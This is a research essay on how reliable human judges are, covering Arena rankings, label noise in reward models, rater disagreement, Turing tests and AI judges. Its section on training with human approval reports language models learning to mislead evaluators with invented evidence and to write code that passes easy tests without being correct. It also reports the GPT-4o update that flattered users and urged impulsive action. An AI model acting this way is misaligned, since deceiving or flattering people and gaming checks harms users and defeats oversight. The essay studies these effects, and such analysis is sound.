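| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | ±5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 | ±9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 | ±6 | 16,158 |
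| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 | ±6 | 18,286 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 | ±4 | 45,315 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 | ±9 | 5,216 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 | ±3 | 84,188 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1503 | ±5 | 22,408 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 | ±4 | 64,074 |

Only 26 points separate first place from tenth, so voters would prefer the leader to the tenth-placed model about 54% of the time. Models further down are even closer together. Kimi K3.1 Pro lost three points in a week and fell from 24th to 29th.

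Arena also calculates the best and worst rank that each model's error bar allows. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose error bars lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose error bars reach above the bottom of the model's own. Gemini 4 Carbon could rank anywhere from first to third, while Claude Fable 5.2's best possible rank is third and its worst is tenth or lower.

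The error bars account only for chance in the votes. The scores are so close that even a small bias shared among voters could change the order. If 2% of voters always chose Gemini 4 Argon over Gemini 4 Carbon for its style, Carbon's seven-point lead would disappear. A similar bias in about 7% of voters would bring the tenth-placed model level with the first.

The order also depends a lot on the task. Claude Fable 5.2, seventh for text, came first on Arena's leaderboard for web pages, which also uses votes. The top ten there spanned 81 points, and the first two models were clearly ahead of the third. This may be because visitors can see whether a web page works but can easily miss a wrong fact in a fluent answer. Or the models may differ more at programming than at conversation.

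Fable 5.2 also led Arena's ranking of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Arena bases that ranking on signs of success or failure in real sessions, such as whether users download the resulting files or express disapproval. Fable 5.2 scored 27.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 19.1%. In the text ranking, Fable 5.2 had the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, perhaps because both answer everyday requests well enough that most visitors see little difference. But Gemini 4 Neon came third in both rankings, so they don't always conflict.

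Automatically scored tests can agree very closely with Arena. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation for ArenaHard. But Zhao and colleagues note that the makers of ArenaHard and several similar tests use this agreement as proof that their tests work. A test validated this way could reproduce voters' shared mistakes, so its agreement with Arena is weak evidence that the voters are right.

An outside check gave a much worse result. Surge AI's staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. One winning answer had invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge presents the disagreements as voter errors, but two people normally disagree on 25 to 40% of such pairs of answers, and the company benefits if customers distrust free votes.

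Researchers who use leaderboards seem to know about many of these problems. For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), eight computer scientists discussed how they choose models. They doubted that leaderboards were trustworthy but still used them as a rough guide. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes to those based on fixed tests, partly because companies can tune their models to the tests. The experimental Maverick showed that companies can also tune their models to voters.

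## What does unreliable judgement do to reward models?

Unreliable labels affect reward models and leaderboards in similar ways. Random mistakes mostly narrow the gaps between scores, while mistakes that judges share distort them. Shared mistakes can do more damage in a reward model, because a leaderboard only ranks existing models, while a reward model is used to train one. During training, the language model keeps writing new answers and shifts toward whatever the reward model scores highly, so a slight bias in the labels can become a strong tendency in the model's answers.

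### From labels to a trained model

A new reward model gives answers more or less arbitrary scores. Training compares the scores with the labels and computes a loss, a number that is larger the worse they fit. For one labelled pair, the Bradley-Terry loss is:

loss = log(1 + exp(-(s_chosen - s_rejected)))

If both answers have the same score s, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer is ahead by 2, and rises to 2.13 when it is behind by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all pairs. When raters disagree about a pair, no gap can satisfy them all, and the best compromise reflects how they split. If a share p of raters prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when:

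gap = log(p/(1 - p))

A preference of 90% gives a gap of 2.20.

In reinforcement learning against these scores, developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal solution multiplies the original odds of writing A instead of B by exp(gap/β). If those odds were even and β is 1, a gap of 2.20 leads the model to write A nine times as often as B, which matches the 90% among raters. If β is 0.5, it writes A 81 times as often.

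### Random mistakes

Now suppose that 25% of the labels are flipped at random. A wins if a rater prefers it and the label survives, or if a rater prefers B and the label flips:

0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.70

The fitted gap falls from 2.20 to log(0.70/0.30), or 0.85, but A stays ahead, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. With a β of 1, the trained model would write A 70% of the time instead of 90%. The developer could restore the 90% by lowering β to 0.39, but the weaker penalty would also magnify every other gap, including any that the raters' shared mistakes created.

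*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this calculation. It replaced half of the training labels with random ones, which flips about a quarter of all labels when each is a choice between two answers. Average accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. With entirely random labels, it was 53.2%, close to chance.

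Accuracy can hide much of the damage, because it measures only how often a reward model scores the preferred answer higher, not by how much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early preference data, and trained two reward models on the result. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the average gap between the two answers' scores fell by half when 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap should halve at 25% or earlier, so the larger model's gap held up better than it would have if the model had fit the labels exactly.

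Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to the same request. The model trained with half of the labels flipped picked answers that were no better than random ones. Its own scores for those picks still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching the scores would have seen steady improvement. Wu judged the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels, so the experiment could not detect mistakes already in Anthropic's data.

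### Mistakes that follow a feature

Suppose instead that a quarter of labels go to the longer answer whatever its quality, and that careful raters produce the rest. If two answers are equally good, the longer one gets:

0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.625

The gap is 0.51 in favor of length. The reward model is trained on the texts and the rater's choice, but not on the reason for the choice. It can lower its loss by scoring longer answers higher, and it will then do the same with answers that no rater has read.

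Training can turn this modest bias into a near-certainty. With a β of 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 165, so the model writes it 99.4% of the time. Even if 60% of careful raters prefer the shorter answer, it gets only 45% of all labels, and the trained model would write it about 12% of the time. Real training usually stops short of the ideal solution, and a developer who notices the problem can penalise length directly, but a bias nobody has thought to measure is harder to correct.

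Real mistakes probably lie somewhere between random ones and fixed rules such as "choose the longer answer". *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous requests produce more errors than simple ones. Which pairs are mislabelled could matter a great deal. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward models lost nearly all of what they had learned, but flipping the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. This is puzzling, because in the Bradley-Terry loss a wrong label on an obvious pair changes the scores more than a wrong label on a close one. If the result holds for larger models, it is bad news, because raters are least reliable on close pairs.

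### When a narrow majority looks unanimous

In theory, the size of a score gap shows how divided raters were, but developers often collect only one label per pair, which can't show whether other people would have agreed. Those who collect several often keep only the majority's choice. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that a vote of three to two then counts as much as five to none.

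Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could distinguish pairs of answers that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. They trained one Bradley-Terry model on the majority's choices in MultiPref and another on every rater's label. The table gives the average probability each model assigned to the answer it scored higher, where 0.5 is a tie.

| Test pairs | Trained on majority choices | Trained on every label |
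|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Most raters declared a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Raters disagreed | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Raters strongly preferred opposite answers | 0.820 | 0.690 |

The reward models were about as decisive when raters disagreed as when they agreed, and most decisive when raters disagreed strongly. Using every label made the models less decisive overall, but no better at identifying the pairs that divided raters. On HelpSteer2, the models were slightly less decisive about divided pairs (0.722 against 0.751 with majority choices).

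One likely reason is that pairs that divide raters often differ in some obvious way, such as length or whether the AI refused the request. A reward model can easily learn which kind of response wins more often. The language model trained with it will then tend to produce what the larger group of raters prefers every time, even if that group is only slightly larger.

### When raters want different things

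*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes this as a problem of "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. Examples include who the rater is, which instructions they followed and whether they were tired.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students about college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80% of the total and lose one unit of benefit each when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the others gain 20 units each. Mentioning it benefits users by 3.2 units on average, but only 20% of the labels favor it. The reward model scores mentioning the grant lower than leaving it out, because binary labels record which answer a person prefers but not how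 much it matters to them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough comparisons between randomly chosen answers, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. This can contradict a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank four answers A, B, C, D, and the other 40% rank them B, C, D, A:

- A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%.
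- B beats A 40% of the time but always beats C and D, so its average is 80%.

The reward model scores B above A, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. That may be a good outcome, because B is nobody's last choice. But the ranking of A and B depends on which other answers the developer included, and raters who understand the rule can gain by misreporting their preferences.

The proof also shows that hidden context is harmless if it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently. The learned order then matches the order of average benefit. Tiredness might come close to meeting this condition, but income doesn't, because it moves opinions about the Pell Grant in a predictable direction.

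Some raters for the HH-RLHF dataset were instructed to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the combined data doesn't identify which instruction each rater followed. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested three reward models on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick an AI into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 52.4% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness labels in 3.7%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. Adding the helpfulness labels weakened the clear preference expressed by the raters who judged harmlessness.

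### Can training on approval make people worse judges?

If raters accept convincing mistakes, a reward model trained on their choices may push a language model to make its mistakes more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by training one language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, both tasks with known answers.

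For the stories, the researchers tried one reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another trained on people's judgements of arguments about such stories. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded a program for passing its two easiest tests, which resembled the light checks people had made in a pilot study. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers paid them more for correct verdicts.

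| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly improved. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so they weren't being lazier. Those answers contained more plausible invented evidence, and the programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seems to have caused the problem.

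It is doubtful how far this applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut off each story after a few hundred tokens, though the average story has about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were not given any of the story text. A language model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it may learn to sound correct instead.

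Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version of the experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full stories, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. During training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. When they used the shortened stories with the newer model, it learned little, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. So the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They also found that the code had truncated about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluations.

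*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They say they deliberately withheld the stories from the task-specific reward model because real raters don't have time to check long articles either. That is a fair way to imitate hurried raters, but their own paper didn't mention it and presented the method as standard practice.

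The criticism doesn't change the fact that the evaluators accepted more wrong answers. But the experiment is best read as evidence of what happens when the reward can't depend on the truth, which is also when raters rely most on surface features. It is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It had finished the release on 25 April and began to reverse it on the 28th. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

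The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and says user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers. But the other changes included how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates their effects. Users' clicks on their own conversations also differ from the labels of paid raters who compare two answers. The case therefore supports the general mechanism but doesn't show how much the clicks contributed.

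It is clearer why the checks failed. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. If training on users' approval rewards flattery, a test that measures their approval will reward it too.

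Naveed and Fain's participants rated flattering versions of a model no higher than the ordinary one, but a preference for flattery too small to show up among 200 people could still matter after training magnifies it.

### Cleaning the labels

Developers can try to find bad labels and remove or reverse them before training. Estimates of how many there are vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* puts the share in HH-RLHF at 39%, while *RLTHF* (2025) treats 25% of the same dataset's labels as wrong because a model's scores contradict them. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) lists estimates from 15% to 42% across several public datasets. A method that counts every contradicted label as an error will also count some labels that accurately record unusual tastes.

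In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the language model from the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. They then scored the results with a reward model that they treated as the gold standard.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
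|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs if most of six reward models reject the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip those labels instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove pairs if GPT-4o rejects the label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Flip those labels instead | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing pairs by a vote of six reward models helped on all four datasets, while flipping their labels helped only on HH-RLHF. *RLTHF* also found that flipping suspect labels on HH-RLHF produced a better model than leaving them alone. The difference between removing and flipping makes sense if many suspect pairs are close calls, because removing a close call loses little, while flipping it creates an equally doubtful label.

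The measured gains may be overstated, because a method that keeps the labels reward models agree with has an advantage when another reward model does the scoring. If all of these models learned from people who like long or agreeable answers, cleaning the labels could even strengthen that bias by removing the labels of raters who didn't share it.

### Correcting for mistakes during training

A noise-robust loss leaves the labels alone and builds their unreliability into the formula. If a share f of labels flips at random, then:

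P(label favors A) = f + (1 - 2f) × P(rater prefers A)

If f is 25%, a developer who sees 70% of labels favor A can recover the original 90% and the gap of 2.20. But the same correction makes a shared bias worse. In the example where the longer of two equally good answers won 62.5% of labels, the correction would raise the estimated preference for it to 75% and the unwanted gap from 0.51 to 1.10.

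Newer methods let the chance of error vary from label to label. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes it depend on the content of the two answers. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how likely each label is to be correct and gives doubtful ones less weight, which raised scores on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7.0 points. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as the judge, so human raters might not agree that the answers improved.

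Huang, Zong and colleagues (ICML 2026) use several people's labels for each pair. Their method estimates the true preference for each pair from the labels, giving more weight to raters with higher estimated reliability, and then re-estimates each rater's reliability from how often they match those preferences. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle, then gives each pair a training weight based on how strongly the reliable raters agree.

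With five equally reliable raters, the agreement score is 1 for a unanimous vote and about 0.03 for a three-to-two vote. The method converts this score to a weight between 0.5 and 1, so even an evenly divided pair counts at least half as much as a unanimous one. Huang, Zong and colleagues report better results than widely used training methods. But raters earn high reliability scores by agreeing with others, so the method should work well against carelessness but poorly against errors that raters share. If four raters prefer a confident wrong answer and a fifth checks the facts, the method will tend to give the fifth a lower reliability score.

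Distributional reward models predict a range of scores that different raters might give, instead of a single score. Zhang and colleagues measured how often such a model could tell a pair that raters disagreed on from a pair they agreed on, given one of each. Guessing would succeed half of the time. On MultiPref, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model managed 46% and their distributional model 62%, though both predicted raters' choices with 66% accuracy. On HelpSteer2, the best result was 65%. These are real improvements, but the models still miss a lot of disagreement.

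A developer can use the predicted range to be cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by nearly the worst rating it might receive, so an answer that some raters would find very harmful scored low even if others found it helpful. The better of their two versions scored the harmful answer higher in 13.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 25.1% for the standard reward model, but it was two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. This caution protects a minority that strongly objects to an answer, but it doesn't help the low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant, and it can't reveal a mistake that all raters make.

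### How much does training still depend on human labels?

As of 2026, frontier companies don't publish what share of their training relies on human preference labels. Lambert calls collecting this data the most opaque part of post-training, and notes that very few open models are released with their human labels. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it combined many reward signals, covering whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed its written rules and whether users liked them, but it didn't say how much weight each one had.

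Human preferences are therefore one input among several, and they matter most where no program can check the answer. Companies still pay a lot for the labels. Lambert puts the cost of a typical contract at about $500,000 and says much of the early work is thrown away. Arena's business of testing models on human voters reached about $100 million in annualised revenue in 2026, though that money pays for evaluation and not necessarily for training data.

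AI judges don't get tired, but they don't avoid every other problem. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that human raters disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. AI labels can also be wrong. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI-generated ratings, went unnoticed for months. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

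How well an automatic check works depends on what it checks. Wen and colleagues used an automatic test to reward programs in their experiment, but the model still learned to write programs that passed simple checks without being correct. The test was too easy because the researchers had modelled it on how people check code when they have ten minutes.

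## Which raters and procedures give more reliable judgements?

The best raters in these studies had practice at the judgement they were making. Five people who often write or edit with language models could tell AI articles from human ones almost perfectly when they voted together, while judges who chatted with AI a lot did no better than others in text-based Turing tests. Repeated items and extra labels catch careless or unlucky ratings, but a mistake that most raters share usually shows up only on items whose right answer the organisers know. AI judges need the same check, because agreeing often with people can't show that they judge better than people do.

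### Who judges well?

Jones and Bergen surveyed their judges after the five-minute games and found no trait that predicted accuracy among both the students and the Prolific workers. Among the Prolific workers, accuracy was related to gender, the number of games already played and how intelligent the judge thought AI was. None of these was related to accuracy among the students. The students had some idea of how accurate they had been, but the Prolific workers didn't.

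Across all the machines they faced, the students picked the real person in 61% of games, and the Prolific workers did so in 47%. The students asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they did better with nearly every kind of question, so their choice of questions probably explains little of the gap. If Jones and Bergen are right that the students benefited from what they had in common with the witnesses, the students may be less accurate when the witnesses are not fellow students.

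Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, found much better judges among people who often use language models for writing. They took 150 nonfiction articles from American newspapers and magazines and had language models write 150 more with the same titles and subtitles. On the first 60 articles, four readers who didn't use language models, or didn't use them for writing, were close to guessing: they recognised 57% of the AI articles but also called about half of the human ones AI. Five readers who often used the models for writing recognised 93% of the AI articles and mistook 3% of the human ones for AI. Their d′ was about 3.3, compared with 0.1 for the other group.

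The five then read the remaining 240 articles without learning how they had done. Some of these were harder because the researchers had paraphrased the AI text or "humanized" it to avoid detection. Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five mistook one AI article for human and no human articles for AI.

This seems to contradict Jones and Bergen, who found that frequent chatbot users were no better at spotting machines, but they asked how often people used chatbots, not what for. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day has little reason to notice how often it writes "crucial" or "testament", two of the words that helped the experienced readers identify AI articles. The inexperienced readers treated any fancy or uncommon word, or a neutral tone, as a sign of AI, so they mistook many human-written articles for AI. Pay and effort don't explain the difference, since both groups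 earned $2 per article and had to write a paragraph justifying each verdict.

The task was also easier than a Turing test in some respects. An article of several hundred words contains far more evidence than a chat of eight short messages, and most of the AI articles came from models that had received only a writing assignment. A model told to play a slangy 19-year-old would avoid much of the vocabulary that these readers looked for. The readers couldn't ask questions, and doing so might have helped them, but they might still be less accurate in a five-minute chat.

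Only nine people took part. To form the experienced group, the researchers found one excellent reader and recruited four others with similar backgrounds. All four did well, so the first reader's result wasn't a fluke, but it is unclear what share of frequent users would do as well.

The skill can also go out of date. One of the five readers recognised 93% of GPT-4o's paraphrased articles, but only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's newer o1-Pro and none of its humanized ones. This reader relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author, the same mistake judges in San Diego made with the slangy personas.

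Practice without feedback seems to help little. In a 2024 study by Rathi and colleagues, readers of Turing-test transcripts improved slightly as they went along, but in their replication a year later, readers did not. Feedback can help, but not reliably. It raised accuracy by about ten percentage points among Czech readers in a study by Milička and colleagues, but hardly at all among readers in a study by Jakesch and colleagues.

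### Items with known answers

A developer can gain the Turing test's main advantage, a known right answer, by mixing in some pairs for which it already knows the better response, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. If raters must get at least 15 of 20 such pairs right, a rater who clicks at random will pass about 2% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time will pass about 99% of the time. These pairs can also reveal an error that all the raters make, which comparing raters with one another can't do, as long as some of the pairs are likely to trigger that error.

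Easy items rarely show which raters are reliable. Many Turing tests use ELIZA as the easy item. In the 2025 study by Rathi and colleagues, readers recognised ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time and the slangy GPT-4o persona only 16% of the time. A developer who screened raters with items like ELIZA would remove the people who weren't reading but keep nearly everyone who mistakes a better machine for a person.

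Developers can plant harder items. Wu and Aji put false facts in fluent answers, and Sharma and colleagues used misconceptions that a model defended persuasively. Both tests helped identify which raters were unreliable or which kinds of falsehood misled them. But developers can only plant items whose answers someone can establish, so a rater's score on them is weak evidence of how well the rater judges tone or poetry.

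### Repeated items, extra labels and "not sure"

Showing raters the same item twice is an easy way to find inconsistent ones, such as the person who scored an identical greeting 10, 50 and 100, but it doesn't show whether consistent raters are right. Rathi and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge with its randomness setting at zero, so it should have given nearly the same verdict each time it saw the same item, yet its verdicts were right 49% of the time. Removing inconsistent raters can also remove some who draw fine distinctions, as the PluriHarms analysis may have done.

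Collecting several labels for each item works well when raters have different weaknesses, but it doesn't help when most raters make the same mistake. On the humanized articles in the study by Russell and colleagues, one of the five experienced readers missed every AI article, while the others recognised 87%, 90%, 93% and 100%. If those four made their mistakes independently, a majority of the five should have caught about 97% of the 30 articles, and in fact a majority caught all of them.

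Letting raters answer "unsure" keeps some guesses from being counted as judgements. Warwick and Shah's judges had this option, as did participants in Yan and colleagues' group-work experiment. The organisers then have to decide how to count those answers, and Eugene Goostman's result was either 20% or 33% depending on that decision. The option also works only when raters notice that they are unsure. Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers were nearly guessing, yet they reported an average confidence of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for experienced readers.

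### Criteria, expertise and discussion

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) combined several remedies on a task where the right answer is especially hard to establish. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. A written guide defined the scale, from 1 for typical language-model output to 5 for a proposal worthy of a full-time researcher. Four people scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

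To measure reliability, Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the conversation. Before the discussions, their preferences matched on 53% of comparisons, about as often as they would by chance, even though they were experts using detailed criteria. Two raters may both follow the criteria and look for a workable method, but disagree about whether the method would work.

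Discussion alone didn't help, since overall agreement afterwards was 49%. But when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, the other pair agreed 68% of the time, compared with 59% when a researcher reported it beforehand. Perhaps people who remain confident after hearing objections have better reasons, or have at least read the proposal carefully. According to Baig and colleagues, some disagreements came from misreading, which a conversation can fix, and others from differences of opinion. The 68% is based on 65 comparisons, so it could easily be ten points too high or too low.

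This casts some doubt on the 95% agreement that the researchers in Stiennon et al. reached after discussing summaries, because they were agreeing with people they had just talked to. Asking someone who took no part in the discussion is a better test of whether it improved their judgement or only brought them into agreement.

Baig and colleagues also kept only pairs in which a researcher's scores differed by at least two points out of five. For proposals written in response to the same question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83%, but left only 19 comparisons. Such filtering produces cleaner labels partly by removing close calls, which is reasonable for a benchmark but doesn't make anyone better at judging them.

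Expert raters help most when the task requires knowledge that other raters lack. Wu and Aji's experts caught more factual errors than the crowdworkers did, but they favored longer answers just as much. The safety researchers presumably knew their field, but researchers in that field had not agreed on which proposals were good.

More time doesn't always help either. In *TASTE*, the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or about six minutes each, before the discussions. A commenter on LessWrong objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion, which may partly explain the low initial agreement. But in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Extra time is more useful to raters who would use it to check a source or run a program than to those who don't know what to check. Paying raters for accuracy has a similar limit,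 since nobody could learn which cues were valid from Jakesch and colleagues' bonus for correct answers.

### Would AI judges do better?

Researchers can test this most directly with an inverted Turing test, in which an AI system reads a conversation and decides whether the witness was a person or a machine. The table shows the share of correct verdicts in two such tests, as well as in Li and colleagues' speech test and Russell and colleagues' study of articles.

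| Material | People | General AI models | Specialised detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats, 2024 study | 65% live, 49% reading | GPT-4 36%, GPT-3.5 31% | 69% |
| Chats, 2025 study | 64% live, 60% reading | GPT-4o 49% | not tested |
| Spoken conversations | 73% | average of nine 45%, best 63% | 96% |
| Articles | inexperienced 52%, vote of five experienced readers 99.7% | GPT-4o with a guide 84% | 98% |

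GPT-4's 36% is too low for guessing. Half of the witnesses were human, and it called only 35% of these human, compared with about 62% of the machines. Someone who knew this could have reversed all its verdicts and been right 64% of the time, nearly as often as the live judges. GPT-4 also did better, at 58%, when it saw 50 transcripts one after another along with its own earlier verdicts, though nobody told it which were right. (Rathi and colleagues write that this matches human readers, but the figure they compare it with is the share of real people whom readers called human. The readers' overall accuracy was 49%.)

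GPT-4o had a different problem in the 2025 study. It called 81% of all witnesses human, although nearly two-thirds of them were machines. It was right about 92% of the people and 25% of the machines:

d′ = z(0.92) - z(0.75) = 1.41 - 0.67 = 0.73

By the same calculation, d′ was 0.81 for the live judges and 0.69 for people who read the transcripts. So GPT-4o seems to have been about as sensitive as people to the difference between humans and machines, but it answered "human" far too often. Rathi and colleagues conclude from its lower accuracy that it was less sensitive, but these figures don't support that conclusion. Telling it how many of the witnesses were machines might have removed much of the gap in accuracy.

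The speech test has a similar complication, because machines had produced the voice in two-thirds of the recordings. A judge who always answered "machine" would have scored 67%, above the best of the nine AI models. Several of the models strongly tended to answer "human" instead. GPT-4o's audio version correctly identified 96% of the recordings of people but only 27% of those of voice systems.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old general models by now, so their weak results are poor evidence about what current models could do. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 was already far better than people at telling human from AI responses to a short story.

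Specialised detectors performed most consistently. For the 2024 chats, Rathi and colleagues measured how much more predictable a witness's messages were than slightly altered versions of them. A simple cut-off on that measure was right 69% of the time, but they chose the cut-off using the same transcripts, which inflates that figure. On the articles, only the commercial detector Pangram was nearly as accurate as the vote of the five experienced readers.

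The speech detector is the most instructive example because it combines human ratings with known answers. Li and colleagues had people rate conversations on 18 features, such as rhythm, hesitation and excessive agreement. They trained a model to predict these ratings, then weighted the features using the record of whether each speaker was a human or a machine. This detector was right 96% of the time, compared with 57% for a model they trained to give the verdict directly. People may notice useful things about a voice but combine them badly. If so, asking raters for separate observations could work better than asking for a verdict.

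The detector may have learned to distinguish the sources of the recordings rather than people from machines, since many of the human conversations came from existing collections and the conversations with machines came from a studio. It was right 97% of the time on three other collections, but none of these contained a real conversation between a person and a voice system, so the result doesn't rule out this problem.

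### What agreement with people can't prove

On preference tasks, researchers usually score an AI judge by how often it matches human labels. TASTE, for example, contains 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher had a clear preference, and scores a model by how often it picks the proposal the researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, with a margin of error of about ten points. Most others were indistinguishable from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models at autonomous tasks. Baig and colleagues caution that 92 pairs are too few to rank the models reliably.

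Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers themselves would score 77%. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate compares one score for each proposal, drawn from people outside the original discussion. On the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures cover only pairs that passed the filters for confidence and score gaps, so they don't show how often researchers agree about proposals in general.

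The trouble with such a score is that it counts every departure from the human label as an error. If labels are right 80% of the time, a perfect judge will match 80% of them, while a judge that copies all the human mistakes will match 100%. In general, if labels are right with probability q and the AI judge with probability a, independently:

agreement = a × q + (1 - a) × (1 - q)

Suppose there is a truly better proposal in each TASTE pair, and researchers make independent mistakes. Agreement of 77% then implies that each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would match 87% of the labels and so beat the researchers' 77%. But suppose instead that on one pair in five, a fashionable idea leads each researcher to choose the worse proposal 87% of the time. Researchers still agree with one another 77% of the time, and the perfect judge now matches:

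0.80 × 0.87 + 0.20 × 0.13 = 0.72

The perfect judge appears worse than the researchers. A model could also score above 77% by learning what is fashionable among the researchers better than any one of them knows it. The score helps show whether a model could stand in for these researchers, which is how Baig and colleagues mainly present it, but it can't show whether the model or the researchers have better judgement.

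This isn't evidence that Fable 5 is the better judge. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, which is a fault whichever proposal is better. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, despite the guide's instructions not to. Fable 5 matched the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs written for different questions. If its overall 60% comes from the same runs, it matched only about a quarter of the other 18 labels.

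An independent check can show that an AI is right and people are wrong. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished physics problems on which GPT-6 Astra reached 98%. Chandra and colleagues, who made the test, first marked several of the model's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions. They could discover this because anyone with the training can redo a calculation. If the test had measured only agreement with the original solutions, those correct answers would have lowered the model's score.

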